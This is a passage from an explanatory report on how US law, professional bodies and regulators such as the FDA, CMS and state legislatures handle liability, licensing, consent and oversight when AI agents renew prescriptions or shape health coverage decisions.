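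Some errors also hurt people who never consented. If the Tanzanian software misses a case of tuberculosis, the patient may infect family members and neighbours. The patient can accept the risk to their own health but cannot consent on behalf of the people they might infect.

Patients may value other safeguards more than the consent process. When Kathiramalai and colleagues asked what would make patients more comfortable with AI scribes, 23 chose assurances about data protection, 17 chose the ability to review the notes, and 10 chose a clear consent process. The survey was small and did not cover agents that prescribe.

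If the agent is safe enough, consent lets patients weigh a faster renewal against a human decision. The consent conversation can also prevent a few errors. For example, a patient who learns that the agent can't see supermarket purchases may mention a potassium supplement. But a clinic can't rely on patients to catch errors that its own checks miss.

Consent is hardest to defend when it mainly shifts the cost of errors to the patient. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that Doctronic's terms capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Since AI renewals were free, a patient harmed by one might have recovered at most $200. By November, the terms no longer applied that cap to renewals, but they limited the company's liability to its insurance coverage.

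## Licensing, professional duty and liability for what an agent does

A patient harmed by an AI agent may have several people and companies to sue, and each can plausibly blame another. Courts would mostly have to apply rules written for human professionals and ordinary products.

### One harmful renewal and five possible defendants

Suppose a health system uses an outside company's agent to renew prescriptions at level A3. The agent renews a 70-year-old woman's lisinopril for 90 days. Another hospital recently found that her potassium was high, but the agent cannot see that hospital's records and does not ask about recent tests. A pharmacist dispenses the tablets. Six weeks later the woman's heart stops, and she survives with brain damage. The prescription carries the name of Dr Adams, who never saw it. Dr Baker supervises the agent by checking 10 percent of its renewals each month, and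 this one was not in the sample.

Her lawyer would rely mainly on three kinds of claim. Negligence means someone who owed her reasonable care failed to provide it and harmed her as a result. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Product liability makes a company pay for harm from a defective product, sometimes without proof that the company was careless.

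Dr Adams is the easiest defendant to identify because the doctor's name is on the bottle. But a doctor who has never dealt with a patient may not owe that patient a duty of care. The patient's claim is much stronger if she sees Dr Adams regularly and Dr Adams agreed to let the agent handle her refills.

Dr Baker owed some duty to supervise, but the patient must also show that better supervision would probably have prevented her injury. That is difficult when supervision means checking a sample, because even a 20 percent sample of renewals would have had only a one in five chance of including hers. The patient's case is stronger if the agent had already made the same mistake with 22 other patients and Dr Baker had skipped the checks. A 10 percent sample would then have had about a 90 percent chance of including at least one of those errors, though Dr Baker would still have had to notice it.

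If a nurse employed by the health system had made this mistake, the health system would have been vicariously liable. Whether anything similar applies to software is unsettled. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as "agents" in the legal sense. The patient would therefore do better to claim that the health system was itself negligent, because it did not require a recent potassium test before letting the agent renew a drug that can raise potassium. The health system might reply that a busy covering doctor would have renewed the tablets too. There is no settled rule on whether a court should compare the agent with a careful doctor, a typical doctor or another agent.

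The developer built the interview that left out the question about tests. US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app. Glenn Cohen, the Harvard law professor cited above on consent, says patients may struggle to get information about how an AI system works, propose a reasonable alternative design, and prove that the system caused the harm, according to remarks reproduced by the news digest Medical Brief. In this case, an alternative design is easy to describe, since the agent could have been built to escalate any lisinopril renewal without a recent potassium result. A patient would find it much harder to propose an alternative if the agent had seen the result and misjudged it.

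Developers also cannot count on a defence that drug companies often use. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who is supposed to weigh the risk for each patient. When an agent renews a prescription alone, no doctor weighs that risk.

The pharmacist has the best defence because they correctly filled a prescription that looked valid. Many US courts don't require pharmacists to warn patients about a drug's ordinary risks, but they do expect pharmacists to act on an obvious error. Pharmacists in Utah's trial can see that a renewal came from an AI system, and a lawyer could argue that this should make them more careful. If courts agreed, pharmacists would in effect have to review the agent's decisions without the time or records to do it well.

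Contracts complicate all of these claims. The health system may have signed an indemnification clause, a promise to cover the developer's losses if a patient sues. Cohen warns that defendants may blame one another and then fight over such clauses. Michelle Mello, who worked with him on the same report, thinks courts are well equipped to resolve the legal questions. She is probably right that they can adapt, since they have applied negligence law to many new technologies. But if the early cases settle privately, they will set no precedent for later ones.

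### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blame for a failure falls on the nearest human, who had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it was closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on operator error. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at that altitude had to take over in seconds.

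A person can be in a moral crumple zone and still have done something wrong, as a later case shows. In 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge Uber. Investigators criticised Uber's safety practices, but also found that the driver had been looking at a phone.

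Dr Adams is almost by definition in a position to be blamed for the agent's errors, because Dr Adams's name is on the prescription but Dr Adams had no part in the decision. Whether Dr Baker is in the same position depends on the job. If the health system expects Dr Baker to judge 900 actions in a shift, it has created a reviewer who will miss errors and can then be blamed for them. If Dr Baker has time to read each case and can suspend the agent, it is reasonable to expect Dr Baker to answer for careless reviews.

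Malpractice insurance does not fully protect doctors from this. When an insurer pays a malpractice claim on behalf of a US doctor, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals check before they let a doctor practise there. A settlement that names Dr Adams could therefore stay on Dr Adams's record for years, while a payment made only on behalf of the company that designed the interview would not be reported there.

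### What Utah waived

Utah's agreement with Doctronic treats discipline and compensation differently. The licensing division waived discipline for the company's unlicensed prescription renewals and for physicians who only lend their names to the renewals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy needed the division's consent because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it cannot grant a waiver without the agency that regulates the field. The law firm Sheppard Mullin, in *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, calls the trial "a significant departure from traditional state medical practice controls".

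Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Anyone harmed by the agent can still sue or seek any other remedy the law allows. Doctronic must also cover claims against the Office and the state's licensing division that arise from the company's work.

The waiver is fair to the named prescriber because a doctor who cannot see a renewal cannot prevent a mistake in it, and disciplining that doctor would not make the next renewal safer. In this respect, Utah has removed a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over.

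But a licensing board can act on a pattern of careless prescribing before anyone is badly hurt, whereas a patient usually sues only after a serious injury. In Utah, the Office takes over part of the board's role. It can end the agreement at any time, and if Doctronic breaks its obligations and has no adequate plan to fix the problem, the licensing division gets its ordinary powers back. This could work faster than a disciplinary case. However, the Office has a stake in the trial's success, because its objectives include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public.

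The waiver also gives doctors an incentive not to review renewals, because it covers a doctor whose name is on a renewal but not one who reviews it and makes a mistake.

The agreement no longer exposes a doctor who has no control over the agent to discipline, but it leaves no licensed person answerable for a renewal that nobody reviewed. The state could fix this by requiring Doctronic to name a medical director who can change the agent's limits or stop it, and who remains subject to discipline for how they use that power.

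Patients who sue can also recover only what the defendant is able to pay. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources", but its main provisions set no minimum level of insurance, and the company's terms limit its liability to its insurance coverage. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, Utah law allows these agreements to include restitution to users, but the main provisions of Doctronic's agreement don't include it. A required insurance minimum, or a fund that pays injured patients without a lawsuit, would make compensation more dependable.

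### What a patient's consent waives

Consent protects a clinician from a claim of treating someone without permission. If the clinician explained a risk properly, consent also makes it hard for the patient to complain later that they didn't know about it. But consent does not excuse careless treatment. A patient who agrees to an operation accepts the risk of an infection that can happen even when the surgeon is careful, but does not accept the risk of the surgeon carelessly leaving a sponge inside.

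If the woman on lisinopril agreed that no doctor would check her renewals, she has little basis for complaining that none did. She can still argue that the agent's interview was inadequate, or that the health system should not have let the agent renew this drug without a recent test.

A clinic could also use the consent form to ask patients to give up the right to sue. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required at admission, partly because a person who needs treatment is in no position to bargain. Many other US courts take a similar view of such releases in medical care. Courts are more likely to enforce an arbitration clause, because it changes who hears the claim but does not abolish it. A court may also reduce the damages or reject the claim because of the patient's own conduct, for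 example if the agent asks about potassium supplements and the patient knowingly gives a false answer.

### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, has published several statements on AI in 2026. They guide the AMA's lobbying and may influence what courts and hospitals consider good practice, but they do not bind courts or lawmakers.

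*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints existing policies that place responsibility on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. Under these policies, developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses, and carry insurance for it. An organisation that requires physicians to use a system must accept the liability if that requirement prevents them from reducing the risk. Physicians should not be liable for a system's performance if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about it.

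This suits the AMA's members, who would pay less often, but the argument for holding developers liable is the same whoever makes it. Liability gives the developer a reason to add a question about blood tests for every patient, whereas Dr Baker can correct only one renewal.

The same AMA policies bar AI tools from generating records or communications on a physician's behalf without that physician's consent and final review. If a prescription counts as such a communication, the policies do not permit Utah's practice of putting a doctor's name on renewals the doctor has not reviewed.

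In June 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, voted to seek laws requiring clinical AI to be part of a physician-led team and to "be used at the direction of the treating physician". The tools would also need to have auditable evidence of safety and respect continuity of care, Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. The AMA's own announcement describes AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. An agent at level A2 can easily meet these conditions. Whether an agent at A3 meets them depends on whether a doctor who approves a protocol in advance is "directing" each renewal, as a doctor arguably does when nurses vaccinate under a standing order.

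Not all the delegates wanted to decide so soon. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today article, reports that LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, preferred further study. She objected that prescription renewals for conditions such as diabetes and depression are more than administrative transactions. Her list also included controlled substances, which Utah's trial excludes. Another delegate, Leanna Knight, warned that poorer communities might get "algorithmic care" while others still saw a physician.

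The AMA's August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), is more open to delegation. It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in practice, overseeing technology and advancing the profession. The AMA writes that it does not aim to preserve every task physicians perform today, and that physicians should help decide which work technology can safely support. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the AMA still insists on keeping humans in the loop. The framework makes physicians accountable for clinical judgment but has no rule for cases where no physician exercised any.

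The AMA took up that problem in October with a framework for agentic AI. Under its starting principle, an agent must have evidence behind it and maintain high-quality performance to take on clinical functions. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework contains four questions, which cover what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The answers are meant to guide decisions on liability and licensure, according to *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026). If an agent can earn authority, the AMA's objection to delegated action is not absolute.

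A second framework followed on October 29. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, as Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Targeting these clauses is useful because making developers liable achieves little if a small clinic must sign a contract that passes the cost back to it.

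### The Federation of State Medical Boards

State medical boards license and discipline physicians. Their national association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), adopted guidance on AI in April 2024, before any state let an agent renew prescriptions. Under the guidance, physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. A physician who uses an AI system must apply human judgment to its output, and failing to do so is generally a breach of professional duty.

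When an AI system advises a doctor, the FSMB's guidance is compatible with the AMA's view. The doctor is responsible for the decision, and the developer is responsible for a defective tool. The two positions differ when an agent acts alone. The AMA's liability policy suggests that the developer should be liable, while the FSMB's guidance assumes that a physician has seen the output. Under that guidance, a doctor who lets renewals go out in their name without reviewing them could be failing in a professional duty, which helps explain why Utah's named prescribers needed a waiver. The Utah Medical Licensing Board likewise wanted a clinician to reassess every refill.

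Holding physicians strictly responsible for what an agent does gives them a reason to refuse a poorly tested one. This works only if they can refuse, and an employed doctor whose health system has already switched the agent on may not be able to.

### Whether to license the agent

Some people propose filling the gap by licensing the AI system itself. They can point out that a medical resident also starts with limited knowledge, works under close supervision and gains independence by performing well. Utah's phases of review already resemble a short residency. Nurse practitioners are another model. State law defines what they may do, and some states require them to have an agreement with a physician. A licence could give an agent a similar scope of practice, along with regular reassessment and a public record of complaints.

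The comparison with a resident breaks down in several places:

| Feature | Medical resident | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of ability | Exams and years of supervised practice | Test results that may not carry over to a new task |
| Patients at one time | A few | Thousands |
| Change | Gradual | A new model can replace the old one overnight |
| Loss of licence | Can end a career | Costs the company revenue |

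An exam would also miss errors that come from the agent's connections to other systems. At the AMA's June meeting, a delegate retold a colleague's story about an AI program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin of 11.2 for an HbA1c result and diagnosed diabetes. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar, while haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen. A system that answered every exam question about both tests correctly could still make this mistake in a hospital that labels its results differently.

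The bigger problem is that software has no assets to pay damages. If the law treated the agent as the responsible professional, its developer could blame the licensed "practitioner" for the mistake, and an injured patient would have nobody to collect from. A better solution would be to license the company for a particular agent and set of tasks, much as states license pharmacies and hospitals. The company would have to carry insurance, report serious errors and seek new approval after major changes. This would keep the staged supervision of a residency without treating the software as a person.

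The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), a bill in the US Congress, would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber under federal drug law if the Food and Drug Administration has authorised the system and state law allows it to prescribe the drug in question. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the bill in January 2025, after a similar one failed in the previous Congress. It has no rules on supervision or liability. The bill appears to have gone no further than committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

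Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, cited the bill as one reason for the resolution she submitted to the AMA's section for private practice physicians in March 2026. She also cited Doctronic and a model bill for autonomous AI providers from the Cicero Institute, a Texas policy organisation. Her resolution would have had the AMA draft two model laws. One would declare that AI may not substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care, and the other would prohibit the FSMB from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The FSMB is an odd target for the second law because it advises medical boards but does not issue licences, and state legislatures decide who can hold one.

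The House of Delegates adopted different wording in June, from a resolution that Pierce traces to the Texas Medical Association. The delegates set the conditions on physician direction and evidence, but only asked the AMA to study licensing for "autonomous and semiautonomous" systems. The AMA took a firmer position in November with a new policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, as the title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* implies. Such a policy need not prevent a state from licensing the company that runs an AI agent.

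## What United States regulators expect

No single US law covers AI agents that treat patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, while states license prescribers and decide what clinics must tell patients. Medicare and the states also limit how insurers may use AI to decide what to pay for. An agent that renews prescriptions could fall under several of these rules, and the rules differ on whether a clinic that reviews an AI system's work must also tell the patient that AI was used.

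### When software is a medical device

A product is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent disease and it does not work mainly as a drug does. Software alone can qualify. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from this definition, including software for running health facilities and keeping patient records, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. An agent that only books appointments is therefore outside the FDA's authority. The FDA assesses each function of a product separately, much as Liu and Liu classify each task, so one agent can have an exempt booking function and a regulated treatment function.

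The Act also exempts clinical decision support that meets all four of these criteria:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns from devices such as glucose sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives the professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
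4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that analyses a continuous stream of glucose readings is a device because the stream is a pattern, whereas a potassium result in the patient's record counts as medical information.

Federal device law comes closest to defining meaningful oversight in its requirement for independent review. The FDA's January 29, 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show what is missing or unusual in the particular patient's data. For a lisinopril renewal, a note that the last potassium test was fourteen months ago would probably help the doctor more than any description of the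 algorithm.

In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions does not meet this criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. The agency cites automation bias, including the tendency to overlook whatever the software does not mention.

However, the criterion depends on what the developer intends the software to make possible, so a tool that displays all the necessary information remains exempt even if a doctor approves forty renewals in a morning without reading them. The FDA regulates products rather than how doctors spend their time, so the clinic has to make sure that doctors review each renewal.

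### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support on January 6, 2026, and replaced that revision with the current version three weeks later. Under the 2022 guidance, software had to give professionals a list of options to qualify for the exemption. According to the law firm Covington (2026), critics complained that developers had to invent alternatives even where clinical guidelines identified one best treatment.

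The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider or, for a patient with cognitive impairment, draft a treatment plan that a clinician then revises and finalises. It may also estimate a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack, but not the risk over the next 24 hours. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the software is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcement without a new law.

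Lawyers disagreed about how much had changed. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, called the updates incremental in its full title. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) considered them more than minor and found it unusual that the FDA had not asked for public comment first. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, had presented them as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI.

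For agents, the change is more than "incremental". An agent at level A2 typically prepares one order for a clinician to approve, a design the old guidance discouraged. A clinician who sees only one draft may anchor on it, while a list of options is at least a reminder that there is a choice.

The new policy still excludes many renewals because it requires that only one option be appropriate. If a patient's potassium result is old, a doctor could reasonably renew the lisinopril for a month, order a test first, or do both, so a tool that recommended only a 90-day renewal would not fit the policy. But the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is appropriate, and the FDA may never see the product.

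### How the criteria apply to an agent that acts

The software in the first example, which warned the doctor about an old potassium result, is very likely exempt. The FDA's examples of exempt software include one that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug. An agent that drafts a renewal for a doctor may also be exempt, or covered by enforcement discretion, if the doctor can see the reasons for the renewal and has time to consider them.

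The exemption does not cover an agent at level A3 that sends renewals itself, because the agent gives no recommendation to a professional, and no professional can review the basis of the decision before it takes effect. The exemption also excludes advice given directly to patients. The FDA considers software that makes treatment recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device, though it does not enforce its requirements against some low-risk products. The reminder agent that moved a patient's levodopa to breakfast would therefore probably be a device.

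Software that does not qualify for the exemption is a device only if it also meets the general definition of one. Perrone (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Doctronic's executives consider their agent part of the practice of medicine, which is regulated by the states. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the FDA's own guidance makes the Utah system a device.

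Penn LDI has the stronger argument. Doctronic's software asks about symptoms and side effects, then decides whether a patient should stay on a drug. If a company could avoid device law by calling such a decision a prescription, the makers of much riskier software could do the same. Utah's agreement with the company does not exempt it from federal device law, because the state can waive only its own rules. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, raises the FDA's authority as a separate compliance concern.

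The FDA has not publicly resolved the dispute. In July 2026, Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had asked for the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Perrone describes this as a hands-off approach. It lets the trial continue, but the FDA does not appear to have judged whether the agent is safe and effective, and a later commissioner could decide that the agent needed authorisation from the start.

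### The eye-screening device of 2018

In 2018, the FDA authorised software to make a clinical decision without a clinician checking it. The software, IDx-DR, examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic take four photographs, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist.

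*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which used better photographs and a second type of scan. They finalized the software and set the accuracy targets before the study began.

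| Measure | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the software flagged) | 85.0% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom the software cleared) | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

These figures come from the 819 people with usable results. The software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease, including 37 of the 38 whose disease threatened their sight. The interval for sensitivity extends below the target, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below it too. But in earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had detected only 33 to 73 percent of cases by the same standard. The device could therefore be a reasonable substitute without being perfect, especially since fewer than half of people with diabetes had the recommended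 eye exams.

The software could also report that image quality was insufficient for a result, as it did for 33 people, ten of whom turned out to have the disease. This is a simple form of escalation, but it helps only if the clinic sends those patients to someone who can examine them.

IDx-DR is a good precedent for allowing a machine to decide alone, but a much weaker one for the agents now in use. The FDA limited it to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. It performs one task, and a specialist examines every patient it flags before any treatment. Utah's renewal agent handles nearly 200 drugs, and in the later phases of the Utah trial it can renew a prescription before any clinician has checked the case. It also hasn't been tested against a standard equivalent to the Wisconsin reading centre. Doctronic's agreement rate compares the agent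 with physicians who see what the agent collected, while the eye trial compared IDx-DR with experts who had better information than the software did.

### The FDA's 2026 questions about agents

The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2026, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most were moderate-risk devices, whose makers only had to show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. High-risk devices need fuller approval based on clinical evidence. If the FDA accepts a maker's plan for future changes, the maker can update the device within that plan without a new application.

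This system has barely been used on generative AI, the kind that writes text and runs most current agents. The Congressional Research Service found no authorised device based on generative AI, and MedTech Dive later reported the same. But the consultancy Innolitics reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that the FDA cleared a narrow product from Updoc, one of the companies in the ADVOCATE programme, in December 2025. That product uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for medical decisions, with a clinician supervising. The sources may differ only on whether this counts as a generative AI device.

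On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI with 26 questions for the public. It proposes to rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The four levels of independence are information, information that directs someone to act, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. These roughly match the distinctions between A0, A1, A2 and the higher levels, except that advice that pushes a patient to act ranks above neutral information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower its rank.

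Risk depends on the stakes of a decision as well as on how much the software does on its own. In Innolitics' summary of the FDA's examples, an agent that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection poses less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advising a patient on an insulin dose can also carry high risk, even though the software only gives advice.

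In a separate passage on agents, the paper says that some may be devices and others not, and it proposes no special framework for them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the agency asks whether agents need extra evaluation because they act in several steps, use outside tools and leave fewer opportunities for human review. One proposed test would examine whether an agent detects that a tool has failed and stops for a human before taking an irreversible action. Testers would also penalise an agent that escalates too much, since sending everyone to the emergency department causes harm.

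The most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises companies seeking authorisation, strongly favours this. It argues that a pre-launch study tests one version on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. That is true, but monitoring catches them only after they have reached patients. This approach is easier to defend for a 30-day prescription renewal that a pharmacist can cancel than for a stroke treatment, where even the first error may be fatal.

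The FDA also asks whether supervisory AI agents could do some of the monitoring. Evaluators would need to measure the errors these agents miss separately from their overall accuracy, as with ADVOCATE's supervisor.

The ideas in the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* are not yet policy. The document is explicitly not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency has the legal authority to do what it describes. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the ideas for monitoring devices after launch may need new authority from Congress. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported that hundreds of comments had arrived by the time the consultation closed in October. The agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance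 on AI, surgical robots next year*. Covington is less optimistic about the timing, because the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later.

### Human decisions about coverage

Regulators have been much firmer about using AI to deny payment for care. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people aged 65 and over. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before a plan denies care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

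In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that under its existing rules a Medicare Advantage plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need a nursing facility after leaving hospital, but may not end payment on that prediction alone. CMS later proposed a separate rule on AI in these plans but decided in April 2025 not to finalise it, so the existing rules still apply.

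CMS is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, which has historically required little prior authorisation. Its WISeR model started in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. The software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician may decide that a request does not meet Medicare's requirements.

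The companies receive a share of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for. CMS adjusts the payment for quality, but the clinician who is supposed to check the machine still works for a company that earns more when requests are denied. A federal requirement for a human decision is a weaker safeguard if the human has a reason to agree with the machine. Utah's reviewers have a similar conflict of interest, but theirs favors approval.

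Another CMS pilot, ACCESS, began in July 2026 and pays organisations for improving the health of people with chronic conditions, largely through technology. Each organisation must name a physician as clinical director. Paying for results could reward organisations that use an effective agent, since they do not have to bill for each visit. Under a companion programme called TEMPO, the FDA may choose not to enforce some requirements for selected digital devices in ACCESS while their makers collect data.

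California's SB 1120, which has applied to health plans and insurers since January 2025, goes further than Medicare. An AI tool may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. The tool must also draw on the patient's individual circumstances, not only on group data. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each denial based on medical necessity.

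These laws let insurers approve requests automatically. That makes sense, because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient without treatment. The ban on delay is harder to apply. If software approves easy requests at once and sends the rest to a slow human queue, it has arguably delayed those requests, even though it hasn't denied any.

A required human decision can also be a formality. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. SB 1120 requires the professional to review and consider the patient's circumstances, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds, but it sets no minimum time. Regulators would have to examine the insurer's logs to find out whether the professional had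 really reviewed the case.

### State laws on notice and oversight

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that generative AI writes for a clinic, hospital or doctor's office. Each message must include instructions for reaching a person and a notice that AI generated it. The notice must appear at the top of a letter or email, throughout a chat, and at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

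California's AB 3030 requires a notice only when an agent communicates with a patient, not when it takes other actions. An agent in a California clinic must include the notice if it writes to a patient that it is safe to keep taking lisinopril. The law requires nothing if the agent sends the renewal to the pharmacy without messaging the patient, even though the renewal affects the patient more.

A newer California law, AB 489, has since January 2026 barred AI products from using titles or phrases that falsely imply that a licensed person is providing the care, so a chatbot may not call itself a doctor. If a service like Doctronic's opened in California, a regulator might have to decide whether a doctor's name on a prescription renewal that the doctor never saw gives the same false impression.

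Two Texas laws require healthcare providers to tell patients about their use of AI, but neither requires the patient's consent. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, applies to practitioners who use AI to help with diagnosis or treatment recommendations, and also requires them to review all records that the AI creates. HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires a provider to disclose the use of AI in a health service or treatment by the date the patient first receives it, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

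The duty to review every record is poorly suited to agents that act on a practitioner's behalf. If an agent renewed 10,000 prescriptions and wrote a note about each, a Texas practitioner who relied on it would be legally required to review every note, not just a 10 percent sample. But HB 149 also created a programme in which companies can test AI with some state rules suspended, and Perrone lists Texas and Wyoming among the states that are waiving rules for medical AI. Texas may therefore relax the oversight that its other law requires.

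Illinois has the strictest law of the group. Since August 2025, it has barred companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for support work, but the AI may not communicate therapeutically with clients or make independent therapeutic decisions, and a professional must approve any treatment plan it produces. Clients must give written consent before AI helps with a recorded or transcribed session. The law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve mental health. Legion Health's agent renews antidepressant prescriptions in Utah. To offer that service in Illinois, the company would have to argue that a renewal is not therapy.

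Other states are moving towards allowing AI more autonomy. Perrone reports that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many of them based on the Cicero Institute's model. Utah's November 2026 draft would give such systems their own legal class.

### Whether review should replace notice

Under AB 3030, a clinic does not need to include the notice or the instructions for reaching a person if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the AI's message. Texas practitioners, by contrast, must both review the AI's records and tell patients about the AI.

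California's exception for messages reviewed by a doctor has a reasonable basis. A careful doctor might correct a wrong dose, which a notice cannot do. The exception also rewards clinics that pay for review, and a message that a doctor has properly checked is, for the patient's purposes, the doctor's own advice. Patients would also learn to ignore the notices if every message carried one.

The exception relies on doctors catching errors during review. If they missed as many as they did in Biro's simulation, two-thirds of the faulty drafts would reach patients without a notice. Patients most need a warning about these messages. Nobody knows how many patients would spot a problem if they saw a notice, but a patient who knows that software wrote "continue your penicillin" may be quicker to mention an allergy.

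The exception also gives clinics an incentive to claim a review that barely happened. Patients in Cavalier's survey were less satisfied with messages when told that AI had written them, so a clinic may prefer to send them without a label. The exception requires a provider to read and review the message, so a doctor who clicks "send" without reading it has not met the legal standard. But the patient can't tell whether the doctor read it, and AB 3030 does not require the clinic to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

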